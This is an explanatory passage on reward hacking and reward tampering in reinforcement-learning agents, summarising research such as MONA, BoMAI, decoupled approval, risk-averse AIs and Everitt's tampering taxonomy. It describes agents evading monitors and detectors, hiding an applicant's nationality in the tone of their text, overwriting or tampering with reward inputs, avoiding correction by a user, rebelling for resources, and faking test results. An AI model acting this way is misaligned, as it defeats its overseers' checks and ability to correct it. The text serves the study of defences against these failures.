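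Deadlines also help. An agent whose goal is to fetch milk as soon as possible could deliver the milk and then spend forever confirming that it had done so. If the verifier gives a final verdict after ten minutes, checking after that earns no reward. *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons, risk aversion and goals that need few resources as ways to make ambitious investments less valuable. A small penalty for each step also works when the remaining doubt is small. At 0.01 per step, the penalty for a single extra step exceeds the 0.0009 in the example above.

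So the objection fails when the reward is final by a fixed time, or when leaving the task adds more risk or penalty than it removes. A final reward gives the agent no reason to keep checking after the verdict, but the agent may still seize the verifier before then. Whether leaving the task adds more risk than it removes depends on the agent's abilities. As its drastic plans become more reliable, they can become less likely to fail than honest work.

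### Penalties and the chance of being caught

Larger penalties deter cheating only up to a point, and they can make honest work not worthwhile, because verifiers sometimes flag honest attempts as cheating. Suppose the verifier wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, all of which would have failed anyway, and deducts c each time. The honest return falls to 0.8 − 0.05c. However large c becomes, the threshold for cheating never rises above 0.95. Once c exceeds 16, the honest return is negative, so the agent does better to submit nothing.

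*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) works through a similar balance for an imagined agent that runs a car factory. The agent is rewarded for the number of cars it builds, and it could raise the count by breaking into the building that houses its computer and feeding in false data. Holtman surrounds the computer with five metres of mostly empty space, adds sensors that detect anything entering it, and penalizes any breach. He first caps the production reward at twice the rate he expects the agent to achieve over the next few months, so the penalty only has to cancel the largest discounted total that the capped reward can reach. He points out that without a limit on the possible gain, an agent would have a strong motive to look for loopholes in the penalty.

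He also warns against making the penalty arbitrarily large, because a capable agent would then stop making cars and put all its resources into guarding the computer against natural disasters and human attackers. This would be useless to the factory's owners and might endanger people who never intended an attack.

In case the agent finds a way past the sensors, Holtman adds a decoy: a simple button inside the factory, surrounded by a second safety zone with the same type of sensors. The agent earns a high reward for pressing the button without setting off the sensors, and any press shuts the system down safely. If the agent learns how to beat the sensors, it earns more by using the trick on the button first, so the discovery leads to a harmless shutdown. The decoy must give a higher reward than the real breach, and the same trick must work in both places. An agent that found a weakness specific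 to the computer's building would have no reason to go to the button. Holtman describes managing the agent's motivation as a balancing act, and expects people to monitor and adjust the settings.

All of this depends on the agent's estimate of q, which may be wrong. Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on a robot and drives it into the computer's building. Its learning system has no data on polka-dotted robots there and wrongly predicts only a 0.027% chance per time step of triggering the penalty. The sensors work and the penalty is large enough, but the agent goes ahead because it expects to avoid the penalty. Holtman considers this particular mistake unlikely, because predicting that radar will detect a robot looks easier than the predictions a self-driving car must make. Simulations could also measure how often a given learning system makes such errors. He thinks the risk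 of mistakes unrelated to the computer would be harder to estimate, such as a change to the production line that makes the factory explode twenty minutes later.

Training can also make detection worse. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns to earn money by emailing ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. A basic scanner would catch the malicious code, but if the developers then trained the agent against the scanner, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. The researchers compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. In the coding example, penalising the attempts that the verifier catches can likewise raise q.

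### Agents that do not look ahead

An agent that values future reward has more to lose if it is caught cheating, but also more to gain from a lasting exploit. Consider a coding agent that does one task after another, with a discount factor of 0.99 between tasks, and is permanently shut down if caught. Honest work earns 0.8 per task, for a total value of 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = 80. A single cheat that earns 1 on today's task, followed by honest work, is worth 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2 if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile only when q, the probability of success, exceeds 80/80.2, or about 0.998. An exploit that would secure the full reward on every task is worth 100 if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile once q exceeds 0.8. The threat of losing future reward therefore does much less to discourage a lasting exploit than a single cheat.

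An agent that counts only reward from the current task has no future reward to lose, so petty cheating is worthwhile once q exceeds 0.8. But it gains nothing from a takeover that brings reward only later. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) build a safety argument on this indifference in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room.

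Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode and can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then the operator has already given all of the episode's rewards, so power over the outside world can't increase them. The researchers argue that the agent would therefore keep doing its task even if it saw clearly how to seize control of its reward.

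The argument relies on the agent having an accurate picture of its situation, because an agent that wrongly believed outside events could affect its current reward might try to influence them. BoMAI learns from experience, and at the start of each episode it plans using the world model it currently considers most probable. The extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), shows that this model eventually includes the fact that intervening outside has no effect on reward. The proof needs a prior that restricts how much information a world model can store, and a formal assumption for which the paper offers only empirical support. The result guarantees nothing about the early episodes.

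BoMAI avoids random exploration, which could be dangerous in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. Instead, a human mentor sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode, and this is more likely when the agent expects to learn more from it. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the mentor's episodes become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and they speculate that it would earn far more. Their proof assumes that the agent's world models include the true environment. The agent would therefore have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, and they describe the algorithm as "not remotely tractable". They hope that practical systems can borrow its safety features.

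Even in theory, the sealed room removes the incentive to gain power outside it, but not the incentive to mislead the operator, who decides the reward. The room also limits what the agent can do. BoMAI could propose a cancer treatment based on data the operator supplied, but it couldn't run a clinical trial and earn its reward from the result.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

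MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) applies short-sighted training to language models without a sealed room. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, which is how agents learn long plans. MONA credits an action only with the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can therefore still learn a long plan if the overseer can see how each step helps.

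Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the high score. They prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval.

One test of MONA used an agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It scored highly in training and badly on the researchers' own tests. The MONA agent received the same rewards for each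 step, but its test-writing earned no credit for the code's later success. It scored lower in training and higher on the researchers' tests.

In a loan task, the agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced an agent that almost never triggered the monitor but still passed on the applicant's nationality by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent achieved roughly the best score possible without knowing nationality.

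In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still kept nationality out of the text and encoded it in the tone. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can find a hidden channel, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused the agent to use one.

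Their simplest experiment was a grid world in which the agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 at each step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent can score twice if it first pushes a block in front of the camera, and the extra point would offset the penalty for up to 100 more steps. The researchers calculated the best policy for different planning horizons. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended, but with longer horizons it blocked the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate approval, the agent performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

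Approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make the final decision and based the approval on the result. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and the hack returned. The researchers suggest that a prediction market could fail similarly. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the prediction was high.

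MONA doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises the expected test cases and returns stored answers. MONA also wouldn't help with the coding agent that has a single attempt, since it wouldn't change that agent's q, penalty or cap. Designers can make the steps small enough for people to judge reliably, but Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be a serious constraint for strongly superhuman systems, which might do a lot of damage in a single step.

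MONA can also make agents less capable. AlphaGo's Move 37 baffled Go experts, who could hardly have approved it in advance, so MONA would have made it difficult or impossible to learn. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited, and advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all.

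### Agents that prefer a sure payment

So far the agent has been risk-neutral, valuing a 50% chance of 100 as much as a certain 50. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose making AI systems risk-averse instead in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper about paying AI systems not to rebel. Developers would let the systems spend their payments mostly as they liked, so that a misaligned system would have something to lose. For a risk-neutral system, the payments would have to be enormous. If it had a 50% chance of seizing all the resources in the universe, it would turn down anything less than half of them, even if it fully trusted the offer.

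Thornley and MacAskill would therefore train AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before, ideally according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. They use α = 0.01 as their main example. Suppose such a system gives rebellion a 50% chance of success, and thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will honour a promise to pay it for cooperating. However large the prize, its utility can't exceed 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. A promised payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when x is a little over $393. They put the necessary offer at about $394, or around 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments at 10% a year.

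The ceiling on utility works like a cap on reward, except that it is part of the system's preferences, so rewriting the scoring code would not remove it. It also has the same limits. Once a prize is large enough, its size stops mattering, and no payment will secure cooperation unless the system thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. A system that was almost sure of winning, or that distrusted people's promises, would still rebel. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge this and hope to make deals with less powerful systems, perhaps including the same system earlier in its training, which could reveal their misalignment or do safety research in return for payment.

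A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this would remove warning shots, because a system would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that a system that accepted payment to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. That works if the system takes the offer, which it would do only if it were confident of being paid.

Too much risk aversion can make a system prefer a small, likely theft to a larger, less certain payment for cooperating. Suppose a system can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01, cooperating has a utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With α = 0.1, stealing wins by 0.63 to 0.51. A less risk-averse system, with α 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, would need about $3.94 million to cooperate, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be worth paying for a very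 capable system. They see this wide range as a margin for error.

One proposed way to train the preference is to pay the agent at each step, with payments sized so that the utility they add is proportional to the reward. With α = 0.01, for example, a reward of 0.5 might bring $29 and a reward of 1 might bring $69, which has twice the utility. The policy with the highest expected reward then also has the highest expected utility. But if the reward function rewards an exploit, the agent is paid for it too, and could become cautious about rebellion while still learning to cheat on its tests. The agent also learns nothing about risk when the return can take only two values, as with a plain pass-or-fail reward, because it then does best by maximising its chance of the higher payment, whatever its attitude to risk.

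Developers can only afford to train AI systems on small gambles, but the proposal depends on how those systems behave when the stakes are astronomical. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over, using several methods to make a small language model, Qwen3-8B, choose cautiously when the stakes were low. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) cites this work as evidence that training can make language models risk-averse. It trains the preference from a written description of the desired character instead of labelled examples, and reports results that match or beat the alternatives. It also reports evidence that this training changes other safety-relevant behaviours. Choosing between gambles with stated odds is quite different from passing up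 an exploit in the middle of a task, where the agent has to estimate the odds itself.

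## What changes when the agent can alter the process that produces its reward?

Proofs that a suitable reward function exists assume that the function will still be running, on accurate information, after the agent has acted. In practice, a reward function is a program on a computer that reads sensors, log files or people's ratings, and designers often revise it when they find mistakes. A capable agent may be able to affect the program, the computer, the inputs and the revisions.

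Suppose a reward function gives 0 for every action of a target policy and −1 for every departure from it. Under this function, no policy has a return above 0. But if the agent can overwrite the function with a program that always returns 1, it receives −1 for that departure and 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later rewards are worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, so the return is 98. Nothing was wrong with the original function, but it no longer determines the agent's reward once it has been replaced.

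### Function, inputs and feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2021) classifies reward tampering by what the agent changes. In *function tampering*, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the program's output. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent could write its own score. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the program intact but feeds it false information. A self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination, and then stop driving.

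In *feedback tampering*, the agent influences the people or data that update the reward function. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings and gradually makes the user easier to please. Everitt and colleagues count feedback tampering as a kind of function tampering, since it also leaves the wrong reward function in place.

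Designers could try to isolate or encrypt the process that produces the reward, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. They look instead for designs that give the agent nothing to gain by tampering.

### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. The reward at each step is

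R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

and the intended values are a = 1 and b = −1. The grid also contains a and b themselves, as two tiles. Stepping on a tile flips its value between 1 and −1. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both values to the intended ones. At the start the values are the wrong way round, so the function rewards rocks.

The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent avoids the user, flips a to 1 and brings in every object it can. If it can move all three, it ends up receiving 3 per step, while the true reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

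To find such incentives in general, Everitt and colleagues draw a *causal influence diagram*. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards, and circles represent everything else, such as the state of the grid or the values of a and b. An arrow runs from one item to another if the first can directly affect the second. The agent can have an *instrumental goal* to influence something, as a means to reward, only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward.

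In the gridworld, the designers want the agent to earn its reward through the path that runs from its action to the position of the diamond and on to the reward. A second path, from the action to the values of a and b and then to the reward, gives the agent an opportunity to tamper. An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so the agent may have no incentive to tamper even when such a path exists. It can't have that incentive without such a path, as long as the designers haven't left a real effect out of the diagram.

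### Judging the future by today's function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. Everitt and colleagues call it *current reward function optimisation*. The agent predicts the results of its possible plans and scores them with the function it has now. Write S for the state and Θ for the values that define the function, with a subscript for the time step. An ordinary agent at step k chooses actions to maximise

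R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

whereas the redesigned agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Flipping a tile no longer gains the agent anything directly, because its future reward function isn't used for scoring. The agent that could overwrite its reward function with one that always returns 1 would count only the −1 penalty.

But tomorrow's reward function still determines what the agent does tomorrow, while today's function scores the results. Suppose the agent is collecting rocks and foresees that visiting the user would make it collect diamonds instead and throw the rocks out. Today's function would give that outcome a very low score. An agent that takes such changes into account therefore avoids the user as well as the tiles and keeps gathering rocks, which preserves the wrong goal.

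The other variant ignores the problem. It plans as though it would choose all its future actions by its current reward function, even though it won't, so it expects to lose nothing if that function is corrected. In the gridworld, the user stands on the direct route, so the agent walks over the user tile, receives the correct reward function and gathers the diamond.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward per step by its own function | True reward per step |
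|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Flips a tile, brings in everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, foresees its own change | Avoids the user, brings in rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores its own change | Passes the user, brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The result in the last row depends partly on the layout. This agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction, so if the user had been standing in a far corner, it would have kept collecting rocks.

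Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the variants depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting users change it. Designers might make this choice unknowingly, because some common learning algorithms seem to favor one variant. Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will next take the action that looks best, may ignore future changes to the reward function. Some versions of SARSA, which uses the action the agent actually takes next, may take those changes into account.

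Both variants need the reward function to be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines could read it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

### Pictures taped to the lens

Current-function optimisation does not prevent input tampering. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles, and the reward counts the diamonds it sees in the goal area. By visiting a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to the camera lens. The current reward function gives the highest reward for covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area, so the agent has no need to change the function. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) had already studied an agent that could alter its own inputs through a device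 they called the delusion box.

In principle, Leike and colleagues' reward function would solve this, because it rewards the agent only while its history matches the intended behaviour. In this grid, that behaviour is to step up, step right and stop, so the designers would already need to know the intended policy.

A more promising remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, bases the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that tapes a picture over its lens knows what it has done, so its estimate of the number of diamonds doesn't rise. For this to work, the reward function must read the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has completed the task. The earlier problem also returns, because if retraining changes how the agent represents the world, the same reward function may misread the new representation.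 An agent that foresees this may resist the retraining.

### The box and the camera

Belief-based rewards require designers to specify which beliefs to reward. Cohen and Hutter, who helped design BoMAI, and Michael Osborne argue that this problem is worse for an agent that has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number is a perfectly accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The set-up therefore assumes that the difficulty of writing a reward function has been solved. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn which actions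 raise the number.

Everything the agent has seen fits two explanations of its reward. The reward may be the number on the box or the number the camera reads. Both explanations predict the same reward as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. Its reward will be 1, because the camera's reading determines the reward, and the agent can then rule out the box explanation. That conclusion is correct, although the designers would call it a misunderstanding.

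Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, conclude that no observation can show an agent whether people were pleased by something in the world or by the sending of the reward itself. The agent may decide it was the sending, whatever people do to show otherwise.

The agent will probably find the test worthwhile. Suppose the test takes one step and, at worst, the agent loses that step's whole reward of 0.6. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can use the card to earn an extra 0.4 now and at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.4/(1 − 0.99) = 40. The test is worthwhile unless the agent thinks the odds against the camera explanation are longer than 40 to 0.6, or about 67 to 1. An agent that cared only about the current step would need to think the camera explanation at least 60% likely.

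Once the card is in place, the agent has a reason to protect it. Someone might always take it away, so a little more security always helps, just as the capped agent always has a reason to check its paperclips again. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the paper, *future ai could present a serious danger to humans*, a sufficiently advanced agent would end up outcompeting people for resources such as energy.

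### Which assumptions are contestable?

The argument assumes the agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of its environment, and that it experiments when the information is valuable enough to justify it. Both assumptions seem close to what people mean by an advanced agent. The argument also assumes the agent chooses actions for the reward they will bring, and training may not produce such an agent.

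The assumption that the agent has no strong bias towards the box explanation is more open to dispute. Designers might try to train in this bias by covering the camera in some episodes and still rewarding the agent according to the box. They would have to deliver that reward by some other route, such as typing it in, and the agent could then suppose that its goal is to maximise whatever number arrives. No set of examples can rule out that explanation, but a learner needn't give serious weight to every explanation that fits its data. People paid by bank transfer, for example, rarely conclude that their employer's real aim is to make a number appear on a screen. Whether a large neural network would generalise in the same way is an empirical question, though the odds of 67 to 1 give a rough idea of how strong the bias would have to be.

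The test also must not put too much reward at risk, which depends on oversight. The agent's return is 60 if it behaves and 100 if it covers the camera without being caught. If overseers permanently shut down any agent they catch covering the camera, even an agent certain of the camera explanation does better to leave the box alone when its chance of being caught exceeds 40%.

The catastrophic conclusion also requires that the agent have enough freedom to gain control of the camera and enough ability to beat the people who try to stop it. An agent with a narrow set of actions, such as BoMAI printing text in its sealed room, may have neither. These seem the easiest assumptions to deny for a weak system, but they become harder to deny as developers give agents more tools. Cohen and colleagues also discuss several ways to avoid the conclusion, including short horizons, risk aversion and imitation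 of people, but have concerns about each.

### Learning the reward while acting on it

Another approach is to design the agent to treat people's feedback as evidence about the reward function they want, and to try to maximise that function. This works only if the agent can't choose what it learns.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child choosing between two careers. The child can earn a reward of 10 under the banker reward function but only 1 under the doctor one. The child will ask one parent and adopt whichever function that parent names. How safe this is depends on what the parents would say.

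| What the child knows beforehand | Can the child steer the result? | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not on which career | No, asking either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | It can change the result, but not in a direction it can predict | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes, by choosing whom to ask | Riggable |

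A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever the agent does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions only help it learn those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. As a partial converse, Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected result as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough.

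A riggable learning process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother under both reward functions. The child in the last row still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 point it would get as a doctor. If the learning process is unriggable, the best policy never accepts a certain loss of reward under every possible reward function.

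An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Either way, the chance that it is rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best to choose the second reward, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

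Armstrong and colleagues use a *counterfactual* to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. Doing so makes no difference if designers instead tell it to maximise what that person would have written if the agent had never been switched on.

They compared the two approaches in a gridworld version of the career example, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counts as correct. When both parents were sure to say doctor, the ordinary learner asked neither of them, because not asking left it with an even mixture of the two reward functions. It went straight for the banker's money and calculated its reward as 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. The counterfactual learner already knew what the mother would say and earned 0.9 as a doctor. When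 each parent was equally likely to say doctor or banker, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but earned a true average of 2.45. The counterfactual learner walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

To get these gains, designers have to define in advance what counts as asking and what counts as a parent, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues add that a counterfactual agent may disregard a real correction if people wouldn't have made it in the imagined case. An agent that seeks information may also go too far, for example by interrogating its user. Everitt and colleagues suggest also making the agent ignore future changes to the learning process itself, so that users can still replace the process if it goes wrong.

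### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues developed a method that works with ordinary training algorithms. As in the later MONA, their agent is trained to maximize only immediate approval. They add *decoupling*, in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step, carries out one, and asks its supervisor to rate the other. Training then reinforces the rated action according to its rating.

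Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves a rating of 0 but adds 10 to the rating the agent receives at that step.

| Action taken | Rating received for "work" | Rating received for "press the button" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press the button | 11 | 10 |

Ordinary training rates the action the agent has just taken, so working gets 1, pressing gets 10, and the agent learns to press. Under decoupling, working is rated one point higher than pressing, whichever action the agent takes.

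Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount to every rating in this way, the average update under a policy-gradient method is the same as it would be with untampered ratings. If chance makes pressing the button more common, further training will on average make it less common again, which is the restoring force that a stable attractor needs. They also prove that their version of Q-learning settles on the actions the supervisor prefers when the agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action, but they have no such proof for large neural networks.

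The method was tested in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The agent's reward or rating is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
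| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with true reward out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row is the benchmark because it had no reason to tamper and presumably knocked the blocks by accident. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from making the agent short-sighted, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. Short-sighted agents without decoupling gathered apples normally but threw a block if they happened to pass one.

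The detector had caught a separate tampering agent in 98% of its episodes. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

The evidence is limited, since each figure averages only two training runs. The supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true reward, so its ratings took account of long-term consequences better than a person's might. The proof also fails if tampering favours some ratings over others. If the button added 10 only to ratings of button-pressing, ordinary training would still teach the agent to press it. Under decoupling, an agent that pressed it in a fraction p of its steps would receive an average rating of 10p for pressing and 1 for working. Training would therefore discourage pressing while p was below 10% and reinforce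 it above that.

In the coding example, decoupling would mean that the verifier judges one program while the agent runs another. Suppose the agent runs code that replaces the tests with a line that always reports success, and the developers restore the tests after each attempt. The tampering overwrites the rating instead of adding to it. If the agent tampers in a fraction p of its attempts, honest work has an average advantage of 0.8 × (1 − p), because ratings are informative only when the tests are intact. Training would push a policy that rarely tampers back towards honest work, but would barely move one that nearly always does. Decoupling also does not protect against a program that fools an intact verifier, because such a program earns its high rating even if the agent proposes it without running it.

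## Does limited exploration keep an agent on the intended task?

Training can't reinforce a program that fools an intact verifier until the agent writes one, and an honest agent may do that only once in ten thousand attempts, or once in a million. Some agents may stay on task simply because they have not yet written such a program.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has suggested "reinforcement attractors" as a better name for reward hacking. On his account, an agent settles into an exploit only after finding it through exploration, so whether hacking happens depends largely on how easy the exploit is to find. His examples include the CoastRunners boat and a robot claw that learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to have grasped the ball. He makes an exception for a system that already knows how its reward works and tries to increase it, since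 it could find exploits through foresight instead of random search.

A more pessimistic argument from 2026 starts from the same picture. Developers begin training close to the behaviour they want and block the routes away from it that they notice, but the wanted behaviour is only metastable, because another behaviour nearly always scores higher. An agent with a huge range of possible actions has more of these routes than anyone can block. Developers also keep adding optimisation power, so training searches more widely each year. How reassuring metastability is depends on how long it lasts, which is easy to calculate for a very simple agent.

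### How long a rare exploit takes to spread

Suppose the coding agent has become so good at fooling the verifier that it always succeeds (q = 1). The exploit earns 1 and honest work earns 0.8 on average, so the exploit pays 0.2 more. Let p be the probability that the agent uses the exploit. Language models store probabilities like this as logits, numbers that can take any value. With a single logit θ,

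p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

A logit of 0 means p = 0.5, and a logit of about −9.2 means p = 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand.

The average return is 0.8 + 0.2p. Plain gradient ascent raises θ in proportion to the slope of the average return, which is 0.2p(1 − p). Each unit of θ in turn moves p by p(1 − p), so

dp/dt = 0.2p²(1 − p)².

Time t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.1, ten updates make one unit. The p² means that rarity slows the exploit twice. A rare exploit adds little to the average return, and a rise in its logit barely changes how often the agent uses it. Starting from p₀, the time to reach p = 0.5 is

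T = (1/0.2) × [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)],

which is close to 1/(0.2p₀) when p₀ is small.

A *natural* gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its logits. In this example, it divides the slope by p(1 − p), giving dp/dt = 0.2p(1 − p). The exploit's probability then grows exponentially while it is small, and reaches 50% after ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/0.2 units.

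| Starting probability of the exploit | Time to reach 50%, plain gradient | Time to reach 50%, natural gradient | Average attempts before the first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 540 | 23 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 50,000 | 46 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 million | 69 | 1 million |

The last column matters because the two time columns assume exact gradients, averaged over everything the agent might do. A real learner learns only from the attempts it makes, so it has to try the exploit once before any update can favour it. Under a natural gradient, this wait is likely to take up most of the time.

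Under the plain gradient, the exploit is also hard to detect early. After 90% of the 50,000 units have passed, its probability has risen only from 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻³, so a developer who inspected a hundred attempts at that point would probably find nothing wrong.

The general case replaces the 0.2 with g, the exploit's advantage over honest work, which is q − 0.8 in the coding example. If g is negative, p falls towards 0 from any starting point below 1. If g is zero, p stays where it is. If g is positive, p rises from any value above 0. An agent with p exactly 0 would never change, but no finite logit produces a probability of exactly 0, and any disturbance would grow. Honest work is therefore a stable attractor if and only if the exploit earns less reward than honest work. When g is positive, exploring less delays the agent's departure from honest work but doesn't prevent it in this model.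 The sign of g can also change during training, as the agent gets better at fooling the verifier.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse, when an agent has already learned an exploit. Suppose it uses the exploit in 99.99% of its attempts when the developers fix the flaw, and the exploit now earns 0.2 less reward than honest work. Plain gradient ascent needs about 50,000 units to reduce the exploit rate to 50%. An agent can therefore stay in Turner's attractor long after the exploit stops being the highest-reward behaviour.

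### Plateaus and local optima

The softmax function extends the formula for p to any number of actions. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) reports that Agarwal and colleagues proved that plain gradient ascent on softmax policies eventually reaches the optimal policy. The proof assumes exact gradients, a separate logit for every action in every state, and training that can start in any state. Under those conditions, training can slow down near an inferior policy, on a nearly flat stretch called a plateau, but it can't get stuck there permanently.

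Mei and colleagues calculated a limit on how slowly the policy approaches the best possible average reward, starting with the case of a single decision. After t updates, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. If c is 10⁻⁴, the bound is 10⁸/t, which takes half a billion updates to guarantee a gap of 0.2 or less. If training begins with K equally likely actions, the bound is 5K²/t, or 20/t for two actions.

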